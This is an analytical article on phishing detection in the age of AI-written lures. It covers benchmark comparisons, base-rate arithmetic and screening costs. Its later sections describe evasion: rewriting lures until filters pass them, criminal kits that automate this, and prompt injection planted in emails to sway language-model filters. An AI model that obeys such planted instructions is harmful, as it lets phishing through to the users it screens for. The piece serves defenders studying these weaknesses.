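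This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI writing, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human-written and AI-written messages come from different datasets, so they can also differ in subject, age and labelling accuracy. Developers may have trained a detector on some of the messages without disclosing it. The benchmark also lacks signals that deployed filters rely on, such as the sender's reputation.

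Some of the detectors were also tested on a task they weren't built for. PiMRef checks a sender's claimed identity against a store of known identities, so bare text probably gave it little to check. ScamLLM comes from *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023), a project that trained a classifier to recognise requests for a chatbot to write phishing emails. It was 94% accurate on such requests, but judging the emails is a different task.

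Two further comparisons in the benchmark are better controlled. In one, the researchers kept the prompts and the procedure fixed and changed only the model that wrote the lures. These are the MCCs of four of the detectors:

| Model that wrote the lures | SecureNet | PhishingV3 | ScamLLM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Claude | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
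| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Ministral | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

SecureNet would look like the best of the four if tested only on messages written by Llama, and like one of the worst if tested only on messages written by Claude. An attacker can switch models in minutes, so a detector's score on one model's messages is a poor predictor of how well it will do against the next campaign.

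SecureNet caught only 7.4% of DeepSeek's phishing messages and XGBoost caught 87.8%, but both have an MCC of 0.20. If the test set was half phishing and half harmless, XGBoost must also have flagged about 72% of the harmless messages, and SecureNet almost none. At those rates, XGBoost would quarantine most of a company's legitimate mail, while SecureNet would let through nearly all of DeepSeek's phishing. MCC doesn't show this difference, so a buyer needs the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately.

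The other controlled comparison tested three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages. One procedure mostly swapped in synonyms, another followed preset rules, and the third let a language model rewrite freely as long as it kept names and other details consistent. Detection differed significantly between the three. SecureNet's MCC was 0.74 after synonym swaps and 0.46 after free rewriting. ScamLLM's fell from 0.57 to 0.01, but SpamAssassin's rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

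The free-rewriting procedure comes from *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), which also used it to test language models prompted to detect phishing. Claude 3 Sonnet's detection rate fell from 98% to about 90%. The rates for SecureNet and ScamLLM fell further, but they were tested on different emails.

### Why the old cues weaken

Chen and colleagues suggest that persuasion is part of the explanation. They used a model to score every message for six well-known persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, scarcity (a limited offer or a deadline) and liking (friendliness and rapport). They then compared phishing with harmless mail on all 21 possible pairs of techniques, including each technique paired with itself. Phishing scored higher on every pair in human-written mail, but on only two pairs, and only barely, in AI-written mail. Harmless AI-written mail scored slightly higher on twelve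 pairs, and the remaining seven showed no difference.

The AI-written lures were actually more persuasive than the human-written ones by this measure. But the AI-written harmless messages were more persuasive too, and often by a larger margin. For each pair, the researchers compared the two changes:

change specific to phishing = (AI median − human median for phishing) − (AI median − human median for harmless mail)

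For liking paired with itself, this is 0.699 − 0.807 = −0.108. Friendliness rose more in the harmless mail than in the lures, so it became less useful for telling them apart.

The results of Eskandarian and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained their classifier on human-written email and tested it on AI-written email from a corpus that included both harmless messages and lures. The detection rate stayed at about 98%, but precision fell from 97% to 82%. Nearly all the extra errors were false alarms, as one would expect if AI makes harmless mail look more like phishing.

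Training on both human-written and AI-written mail brought the classifier's accuracy back to 97%. However, the same commercial models had written the AI emails in both the training and test sets, so this doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on emails from a new model. The simplest version of the classifier caught only 45% of the human-written phishing when it was trained on AI-written mail alone.

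SecureNet tended to miss lures that scored high on the persuasion principle of liking, while XGBoost and Rspamd tended to catch them. These are correlations, and none of the detectors is known to measure persuasion itself, so the results don't show that persuasion explains which lures each detector misses.

The wording of the request was a more consistent clue to whether PhishingV3 would catch a lure. Among the lures that SecureNet caught, Chen and colleagues compared those that PhishingV3 also caught with those it missed. For all five generators in that comparison, the missed lures were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent language. They were also less likely to mention a login or directly ask for information. A conversational tone made no significant difference. PhishingV3 seems to depend on attackers stating their demands bluntly, which a language model can easily avoid.

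### Language models as detectors

A language model should be better at recognising an indirect request. Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was, with 50% as the threshold for flagging an email.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, from the trial on volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
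| AI-written by five models, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the model |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing overall and had no false positives. All ten of its misses were ordinary phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. They had also warned that some of those emails might be in the models' training data, but any such overlap didn't help Claude much.

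A lower threshold would not have helped GPT-4o separate Claude's lures from harmless emails, because the model gave the lures an average suspicion score of 24 out of 100 and the harmless emails an average of 22.

Claude's result is impressive, but the test was narrow. One phishing tool, using a single prompt template, produced 301 of the 363 malicious emails, so the 100% rates mostly show that Claude could recognise one style of lure. The test also had only 18 harmless emails, so Claude's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 15% even though it flagged none of them. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no mistakes on *n* harmless emails, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Cidon and colleagues set a target of one false positive in a million for BEC-Guard, and supporting that target would take about three million harmless emails with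 no mistakes.

Not all newer models raise so few false alarms. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of the harmless emails in English, but 17% in Chinese, 25% in Hindi and 31% in Bangla. GPT-4o's rate varied less, staying between 10% and 14% in all four languages. Grok-3 caught every attack, but also flagged 24% of the harmless English emails and around 40% or more in the other languages. A multinational company that tested Claude Sonnet 4 only in English would badly underestimate its false alarms in other languages.

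Toth and colleagues ran a much larger test. They had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 real emails, bringing the total to 23,100. The model rewrote harmless emails as well as malicious ones, so a detector could not tell them apart by recognizing AI writing. Given only the subject and body, Gemini-3.1-Pro classified just 33 phishing emails as valid but flagged 398 valid emails as phishing. Qwen-2.5-72B missed 1,190 phishing emails but flagged only 29 valid ones.

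Adding the sender, links and attachment names cut Gemini's errors to 13 and 215. Working filters also use such details, but the size of the gain is suspect. A language model had invented most of the details, under a rule that generated phishing emails could use only lookalike or made-up domains, while harmless ones could use real company domains. A detector that recognised real domains could therefore identify some harmless emails from the domain alone.

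### When every model gets full marks

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) gave the job of managing an inbox to six recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six caught every phishing email taken from public collections and complied with none of the requests.

These results don't show that the models have solved phishing detection. Most of the collections are well over fifteen years old, so the models were very probably trained on much of the material. Toth and colleagues list two of the sources, SpamAssassin and CEAS-08, as containing spam and harmless mail but no phishing, so some of the messages labelled as phishing were probably ordinary spam. The scoring was also lenient. A model got credit for reporting, archiving or ignoring a phishing email, and even for choosing to unsubscribe, which in practice could mean clicking the attacker's link.

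The result shows that all six models catch crude, familiar lures, while XGBoost-style classifiers and older language models still fail on simple material. But a test that every model passes can't help a buyer choose between them, and it doesn't show how well they would perform against an attacker who rewrites each lure after the detector blocks it.

Failing a fixed test is much stronger evidence than passing one. If a detector catches only 7.4% of the lures from a widely available model, any criminal could evade it by accident, just by using that model. Catching 99% shows only that the detector can separate the lures in the test from the harmless mail in the test, at that threshold and, if the detector is a language model, with that prompt. The 99% is more convincing if the harmless mail is recent, private and partly AI-written, and if the lures come from several models that played no part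 in the detector's training.

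## Working out what a detection rate means when attacks are rare

Researchers often build fixed tests with about as many attacks as harmless messages, but attacks are much rarer in real mail. Cidon and colleagues found fewer than one BEC email in every 50,000 messages their customers received, and a spam filter had already screened those messages. A detector that does very well on an even mix can be nearly useless on real mail, even if its detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same.

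### A million messages, ten attacks

A hypothetical company with 10,000 employees receives a million messages a day, or roughly 100 per employee. Ten of the messages are spear phishing. Its detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would look good in most published tests.

On an average day the detector catches 9.9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless messages, or about 10,000. The company therefore gets about 10 true alerts among 10,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.1%.

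Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any detector. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = (*b* × *d*) / [*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

The numerator is the share of all messages that are attacks and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and get flagged. Here *b* is 0.00001, so the precision is 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.0099999), or about 0.001.

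The rule is often easier to use with odds:

odds that a flagged message is an attack = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (*d* / *f*)

An alert from this detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, which is strong evidence. But the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so after the alert they are only about 1 to 1,010.

Precision is much higher for bulk spam because spam is so common. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 was spam, a category in which it includes some scams, phishing and malware. If 450,000 of the million messages are spam, the same detector catches 445,500 of them and wrongly flags 5,500 harmless messages. Its precision is then about 99%, which makes it look almost perfect. But the number of false alarms has fallen by less than half, and 5,500 lost emails a day is still a lot.

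### From alerts to analyst hours

Someone has to check the alerts. Security staff at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California dismissed more than 98% of their alerts in about 2 seconds each, by glancing at the subject, sender and link (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, 2017). The rest took about 30 seconds each.

At that speed, checking 10,000 alerts takes about seven hours, which would take up one analyst's whole day. Alerts from most detectors would probably take far longer to check. The laboratory's false alarms included emails that were obviously not spear phishing, with subjects like "Never Lose Your Keys, Wallet, or Purse Again!", whereas a detector that analyses wording raises false alarms on messages that read like phishing. At one minute per alert, the company needs 167 hours of work a day, or 21 analysts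 on eight-hour shifts, to find ten attacks.

The company could skip the review and quarantine everything the detector flags. Each employee would then lose about one legitimate email a day.

To find the false-positive rate that a given precision *P* requires, rearrange Bayes' rule:

*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × *d* × (1 − *P*) / *P*

For half the alerts to be real (*P* = 0.5), *f* must be about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than the detector's 1%. In the table, the detection rate stays at 99% and each alert is assumed to take one minute.

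| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 167 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% | 1.8 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 91% | 11 minutes |

Raising the detection rate hardly changes these numbers. Even a perfect rate would add only one true alert every ten days, and it would not reduce the number of false alerts.

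### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson first stated this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which deals with computer break-ins rather than email. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines logged a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records were evidence of an attack.

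He calculated that even with perfect detection, only about two-thirds of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share fell to 58%. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 events, about 2% of alarms would be real, and he wrote that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that a detector is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. The same holds for any monitor that looks for rare events, including one that watches other AI systems.

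The argument's weakest part is Axelsson's estimate of how many false alarms people will tolerate before they stop paying attention. There were no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that if half the alarms are false, most operators have already lost faith in the system. Security staff who expect false alarms may be more patient. The Berkeley analysts did work through thousands of alerts that were nearly all false, but each one took them only seconds.

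Axelsson also compared published results with his target. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close, though he doubted that they would do as well in real use as in tests. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more harmless activity while the number of intrusions probably wouldn't grow as quickly.

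### What published precision becomes at realistic base rates

Precision measured on a test set only applies at that test set's base rate. The best of the four systems that Malik and colleagues compared reached 71.4% precision because about half of the test set was phishing. At its false-positive rate of 38%, the company with a million messages a day would get about 380,000 false alarms a day. The other three systems had precision between 65% and 70%. The researchers concluded that a detector of this kind needs a review or escalation policy, but no review team could keep up with the alarms at a realistic base rate.

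Better models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 had a false-positive rate of 2.4% on English email, which would mean 24,000 false alarms a day for about nine attacks caught. Results on websites are similar. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), a GPT model wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless sites and a Gemini model 6.2%. Newer models are probably better, but their false-positive rates would have to be thousands of times lower than these to reach 1 in 100,000.

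Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, measured the effect directly, also on websites. They collected about 617,000 pages and built test sets in which between 0.05% and 24% of the pages were phishing. For each detector they set the threshold that caught 90% of the phishing and recorded the precision. These are the results for the best detector, a small language model that they had trained on their own data, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they only prompted:

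| Share of pages that are phishing | Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 4% |

Applying Bayes' rule to the trained model's precision in the first row gives a predicted precision of about 6% in the last row. The measured 9% is a little higher, possibly because the sets with the fewest attacks contain too few phishing pages for reliable averages. Even a base rate of 0.05% is 50 times the one in the company example. Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in earlier research on phishing websites to unrealistically high base rates, and name three well-known systems whose developers tested them on sets that were half phishing.

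### When the mail changes and the detector doesn't

Suppose attackers, helped by language models, send the company 100 spear-phishing messages a day instead of 10. The detector now raises 99 true alerts a day, still among about 10,000 false ones, so its precision rises from 0.1% to 1%, or from one attack per thousand alerts to one per hundred. Meanwhile, the number of missed attacks rises from one every ten days to one a day. A security team that tracked only precision would report an improvement even though more attacks were reaching employees.

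Changes in harmless mail can do damage too. Imagine that the detector treats AI style as a warning sign, so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless human-written messages and 5.5% of harmless AI-written ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.) When 10% of harmless mail is AI-written, the overall false-positive rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

Then the staff, customers and suppliers start using AI for most of their email, and the AI-written share of harmless mail rises to 60%:

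0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 5.5% = 3.5%

The company now gets 35,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alert in 3,500 is a real attack. The attackers haven't changed their methods, and the detector still catches 99% of what they send. To get back to 10,000 false alarms a day, the company has to raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through, or retrain the detector to give AI style less weight. If it does neither, false alarms will keep increasing as more honest correspondents start using writing assistants.

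### Two detectors that met the constraint

Some deployed systems reached very low false-positive rates well before today's language models. Their designers first narrowed down which mail to judge, then relied mainly on evidence other than wording.

Ho and colleagues had records of 372.5 million emails sent to and from the Berkeley laboratory between March 2013 and January 2017, and fewer than ten known spear-phishing attacks. They looked for credential spear phishing, in which an email leads the victim to a fake login page. The laboratory's security team agreed to a budget of 10 alerts a day, out of a median of about 263,000 emails. The detector worked like this:

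1. Ignore every email unless someone clicks a link in it. Only about 2 million of the 372.5 million emails passed this step.
2. Describe each click with four numbers. Two cover the link's domain: how often employees had visited it before, and how long before the email arrived they first did so. Two cover the sender, for example how many days that name and address had appeared together.
3. Compare the click with the others from the past month. It scores a point for each one that it matches or exceeds in suspiciousness on all four numbers.
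4. Alert on the highest scores, up to the budget.

A detector catches many more attacks with the same number of alerts if it requires a click to be suspicious on every number. Standard anomaly detection methods also flag events that are unusual in only one respect, or in a harmless direction, such as a domain with unusually many visits. With the same four numbers and the same limit on daily alerts, three standard methods caught 3 or 4 of 19 known campaigns, while Ho and colleagues' method caught 17. To catch 17, the best of the three needed 91 alerts a day and the worst needed 2,455.

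The false-positive rate was about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Precision was still very low because attacks on the laboratory were so rare. Cidon and colleagues put it at one real attack in 500 alerts, not much better than in the company example. Yet an analyst could check a month of alerts in under 15 minutes. Low precision is tolerable if there are few alerts and each one is quick to dismiss.

The detector raised an alert only after someone had clicked, so the victim might already have typed in a password. It couldn't see visits to encrypted web pages, which now make up most of the web, and it missed one successful attack whose fake login page was on Dropbox. The figure of 17 out of 19 may also overstate its detection rate, since it leaves out any campaigns that neither the laboratory nor any version of the detector found. However, the researchers had no access to the text of the emails, so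 using a better writing model would not have helped an attacker evade this detector, though the emails might have persuaded more people to click.

Cidon and colleagues meant BEC-Guard to work without analysts, so it needed high precision as well as few alerts. They had found 4,221 BEC attacks in a sample of 200 million emails from June 2018. They trained the detector on half the sample and tested it on the other half.

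| | Header check alone | Header check, then text or link check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 100% | 96.9% |
| False-positive rate | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| Precision | 11.7% | 98.2% |

(The last two figures in the right-hand column don't quite fit together. A precision of 98.2% implies about 38 false alarms in the 100 million test emails, or 1 in 2.6 million, which still meets the researchers' goal of 1 in a million.)

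The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how two fairly ordinary checks achieve this. In the sample, the odds that an email was BEC started at about 1 to 47,000. If the sender seems to be impersonating an employee, the odds rise by a factor of about 6,300, to roughly 1 to 7.5. One in eight or nine of the messages that reach the second check is therefore an attack, which is much closer to the mix in a fixed test. The second check can wrongly flag about 1 in 400 of the harmless messages it receives and still have a precision of 98%. If it ran on all the company's mail, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day.

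The detection rate is less trustworthy than the precision. Cidon and colleagues found the attacks in their sample by searching for emails that fitted their assumptions about how BEC works, and counted everything else as harmless, so an undetected attack of an unexpected kind would not have counted as a miss. They also looked at five organisations that had reported missed attacks, where BEC-Guard had caught 60 in a month and missed at least 5. Two of the missed emails impersonated someone outside the company, one used a job title instead of a name, and the text check misclassified the other two. In the main test, BEC-Guard missed one attack that asked for gift cards, because no attack in the training data had done so.

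*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) describes a separate detector for attacks from hijacked employee accounts, which BEC-Guard doesn't cover. That detector raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails that employees sent.

### The price of reading everything

An attacker pays only for the lures. Tailored ones cost about $0.03 each, so ten cost about $0.30, but the company has to screen a million messages to find them.

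Suppose a language model reads 1,000 tokens per message, including its instructions, and generates a 50-token verdict. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* lists prices per million tokens read and generated. *Claude API Pricing 2026* (Schiesel, 2026) gives the same overall range for October 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens (read / generated) | Cost for a million messages |
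|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $125 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $5,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $12,500 |

With Opus, the company would spend $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, while an attacker would spend 30 cents a day. If the model reasons for 500 tokens before each verdict, the company's daily cost rises to $15,000. Finout lists a 50% discount for batch processing and larger discounts for repeated instructions, but these wouldn't close the gap.

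This company can afford to run Haiku on all its mail at $125 a day, so cost is a weaker argument against screening everything than it used to be. Cost still matters to a provider with a billion messages a day, which would pay $125,000 a day for Haiku or $5 million for Opus. Any model with a false-positive rate of even 1% would still give the analysts more alerts than they could handle if it judged every message alone.

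Defenders therefore usually put language models behind cheaper filters, in what is called a cascade. If the company's existing detector passes its 10,010 daily alerts to Opus, the bill falls from $5,000 to about $50. Suppose Opus then confirms 95% of the attacks and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless messages. The analysts get about 9 real attacks and 100 false alarms, which take less than two hours to review at a minute each. The 1% is optimistic, though, because the harmless messages that reach Opus are the ones the first detector wrongly flagged, and Opus will probably misclassify these more often than ordinary mail.

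The savings also depend on how much mail the cheap filter can settle by itself. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, built a cascade in which a simple classifier first examines an email's links and estimates the probability *p* that it is spam. The system measures how uncertain that estimate is with the formula

uncertainty = −*p* × log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%. A small language model reads the text if the uncertainty is 0.5 or more, which means *p* is between about 11% and 89%. Emails with no links always go to the language model, which is sensible because many BEC emails are plain text. The cascade sent 77% of the emails in one test set to the language model and 45% in another. It was also slightly more accurate than the language model alone.

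The system is weak against emails with harmless-looking links. If the link classifier puts *p* below about 11%, the system delivers the email without analyzing its text. Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew this rule could exploit it.

Every cascade has a version of this weakness, because a later stage can't catch what an earlier one has let through. If the first filter catches only 60% of a new kind of lure, the whole system catches at most 60%, however good the later model is.

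Such a failure is also hard to notice, because messages the cheap filter clears produce no alerts. The company could have Opus read a random 1% of the cleared mail for another $50 a day. But if four attacks a day were getting past the filter, that sample would include one only about once every 25 days.

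## Testing a detector against an attacker who adapts

A fixed test runs each lure through the detector once. A criminal whose email lands in the spam folder can change it and send it again, and language models make new versions very easy to produce. An adaptive attacker learns which messages the filter blocked and changes the next ones. Against this attacker, a detector that stops 98% of first attempts might still stop nearly all attacks, or only about a third. The result depends on how much the attacker can see, how often they can try, and whether rewriting a lure changes the evidence the detector relies on.

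### What the attacker sees and how often they can try

Researchers usually describe attackers by their view of the detector:

| What the attacker sees | How they might see it | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | They email strangers and hear nothing back | Guess, using general knowledge of filters |
| Delivered or blocked | They have a mailbox behind the same filter | Try variants until one arrives |
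| A score | The filter, or a similar one, reports a number | Keep any change that lowers the score, even while the filter still blocks the message |
| The model itself | They run a copy on their own machine | Work out which changes matter most, with unlimited tries |

Anyone can open a Gmail account, so attackers can usually find out whether Gmail delivers a message. Getting a mailbox behind a particular company's filter is harder.

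The idea goes back to spam filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), treated filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, and the filter's designer anticipates the changes with the lowest total penalty. They assumed that each side knew everything about the other. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) and studied how much a spammer could work out only by sending test messages. For simple filters that add up a weight for each word, a manageable number of tests was enough to find a message close to the lowest-penalty one that would pass. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they found that a spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 innocent words per message, or only 30 if the spammer could send test messages.

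*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) turns the attacker's budget into a measurement. The minimal evasion cost (MEC) of a caught attack is the smallest total cost of changes that would get it through. The survival rate at a budget *B* is then

S(*B*) = Pr(MEC > *B*)

S(*B*) is the share of caught attacks that the detector would still catch if the attacker spent up to *B* on changing each one. Suppose rewording a lure costs 1 unit, a new domain costs 10 and a new bank account costs 100. If rewording alone gets 30% of the caught lures through, S(1) is 70%. The researchers show that when a sizeable share of attacks can escape through one cheap change, no choice of classifier can fix the problem. The designer has to use different evidence or make the change more expensive. Their model only covers attackers who remove warning signs, so it gives a lower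 bound on what a real attacker could do.

Most experiments let the attacker change only the text, but real attackers can change more than the wording. *CyberCane* (2026) assumes an attacker who registers lookalike domains that pass authentication, puts links on legitimate file-sharing services and writes fluently about the target's industry.

### The arithmetic of retries

Let *q* be the probability that one variant of a lure gets past the detector. If the verdicts on different variants are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* variants passes is

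1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each variant of a lure has a 2% chance (*q*) of evading the detector and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty variants gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the verdicts are fully correlated, every variant gets the same verdict, and the chance stays at 2% however many the attacker sends.

Real detectors fall somewhere between these. Suppose a detector has a weak spot for one lure in ten, so that each variant of that lure has a 20% chance of getting through, while variants of the other nine never do. The average chance for a single try is still 2%.

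| Tries | Independent verdicts | One lure in ten is weak | Fully correlated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% | 2% |

A fixed test with one try per lure would give all three detectors a detection rate of 98%.

The independent case can be even worse than the table shows. An attacker who finds a variant that gets through to a test mailbox can send it to thousands of people behind the same filter, and nearly all of them will receive it until the filter learns to recognise the text or someone reports it.

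Verdicts are closer to independent when the detector relies on wording. In the benchmark of ten detectors, changing only the rewriting procedure greatly changed several detectors' results. Language models add some randomness because they can give different verdicts on the same email. If the detector judges each copy afresh, a persistent attacker gets extra chances even without rewriting the email. Storing the first verdict and applying it to near-identical messages would remove those extra chances.

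Verdicts are more correlated when the detector relies on features the variants share, such as the sending account, the link's destination or the bank account in the invoice. The filter may also start treating a sending account as suspicious after, say, five blocked messages. Later tries from that account are then less likely to succeed than the first, so an attacker who wants fifty tries without this penalty needs ten accounts. The attacker has to get those accounts separately, even though a language model can write the messages at almost no cost.

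### Rewriting without feedback

*Next-Generation Phishing* is the best-known experiment on rewritten lures against deployed filters, though by now it is mainly of historical interest. In 2024 the researchers took 600 old phishing emails and 600 harmless ones and had GPT-4o rewrite the phishing in two ways, once from an instruction alone and once with three worked examples added. They then recorded which emails Gmail and Proofpoint, a commercial filter, let through, and ran the same test on the open-source SpamAssassin. These are the phishing emails that each one missed:

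| Filter | Original | Rewritten from an instruction | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |

(The paper prints slightly different detection rates, apparently because it swaps the labels of two columns. The counts of missed emails fit its accuracy figures.)

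Gmail's misses rose more than tenfold, but on a second set, with 400 phishing emails about financial scams, the examples added little or nothing. Gmail missed 4 originals, 49 emails rewritten from the instruction and 51 rewritten with examples. The corresponding figures for Proofpoint were 1, 27 and 24.

The set-up was also artificial. Gmail wrongly flagged 27 of the 600 harmless emails, or 4.5%, which would be far too many in an ordinary inbox. Old newsletters and discussion posts sent from researchers' accounts were probably unusual traffic for Gmail's filter, so its misses may be unrepresentative too.

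This attacker had no feedback. The model used general information about what filters look for and made one attempt at rewriting each email. If Gmail's verdicts on further versions were independent, five attempts per lure would raise the success rate from 19.5% to about 66%. The study didn't test this, and the true figure depends on how correlated the verdicts are.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, from December 2025, repeated the exercise with language models as the detectors. The researchers picked phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all caught, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English. Of the 189 usable results, GPT-4o missed 8 (4.2%), Claude missed 24 (12.7%) and Grok missed none. Grok also flags a lot of harmless mail, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Claude apparently also missed one of the 189 originals on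 a second run, so its verdict on that email changed without any rewriting.

The detector's instructions mattered more than the rewriting. On a set of 180 harmless emails and 20 phishing emails, Grok's detection rate ranged from 65% with a minimal prompt to 97.5% with one that listed warning signs, but that prompt also cut precision from 71% to 34%. These rates are rough because the set had only 20 phishing emails. A defender who adjusts the prompt between two tests could easily mistake the prompt's effect for a change in the attack.

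All three models caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in English, Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, so translation didn't hide the attacks. But the models gave more false alarms in the other three languages than in English, and an operator who raised the threshold to remove them would let more attacks through.

### Instructions planted in the email

A language model reads its operator's instructions and the email as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in the email that is meant for the model, such as a claim that someone has already verified the message. This is called prompt injection. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it only turns words into a score.

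In the December 2025 experiment, the researchers added six kinds of planted instruction to each of the 189 rewritten emails, making 1,134 tests. Claude missed 33 (2.9%), Grok 18 (1.6%) and GPT-4o 13 (1.1%). In a separate test with one kind of instruction and 1,000 unmodified phishing emails, Grok missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude 1.3%.

The researchers count all these misses as successful injections, but many of Grok's could have happened without the planted instructions. The models had already classified the same 1,000 phishing emails without those instructions, in a balanced test that also included 1,000 harmless emails. The paper reports only overall accuracy for that test, which was 88% for Grok, and not how many phishing emails each model missed.

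For the 189 rewritten emails, the paper does report how many the models missed without planted instructions. Claude missed 24. At that rate, it would have missed about 144 of the 1,134 emails with planted instructions, but it missed 33. GPT-4o would have missed about 48 but missed 13. The instructions seem to have made the emails easier for these two models to catch, presumably because legitimate senders don't tell a spam filter what to conclude. Only Grok did worse, going from no misses to 18.

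The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, but its results for rewriting and planted instructions never exceed 12.7%. The six planted instructions were simple and fixed. An attacker who could see each verdict would drop the wordings that backfired and try others, so these low rates are reassuring only about attackers who don't adapt.

### Do criminals get this feedback?

Sellers of several phishing kits advertise a way to test whether emails will get past spam filters. Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) describes a $5,000 kit laid out like marketing software. It sends test emails to the operator's own mailboxes and checks whether they reach the inbox or the spam folder, so the operator can change the text or the sending server before the real campaign. This feedback corresponds to the "delivered or blocked" row in the table of attackers.

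InboxPrime AI gives attackers weaker feedback. According to Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025), its spam-check module checks drafts for common triggers and suggests corrections. The attacker learns about filters in general, but the target's filter may work differently. The developer switched from subscriptions to selling the source code for $1,000, and the network around the kit had about 1,300 members in November 2025.

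Udinmwen (2026) reports in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* that a newer kit, TheMailer, automatically tests emails against spam filters and rewrites blocked ones until they get through. The kit reportedly costs $6,000 and runs on the buyer's own server. With SpamGPT, a person had to read the result and decide what to change. If TheMailer works as described, an attacker can make fifty attempts with no more effort than one.

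These are mostly descriptions of products, and criminals exaggerate in advertisements. Information Age's *SpamGPT turns AI into phishing playbook* quotes one that promises buyers can "say goodbye to lost emails and spam folders forever". Varonis illustrated its account with advertisements and screenshots but named no campaign. emailexpert's *SpamGPT* notes that public confirmation of attacks linked to the kit is limited. InboxPrime's 1,300 members may include people who never sent an email with it. Abnormal AI, which expects the kit to beat older filters, also sells a product that competes with those filters.

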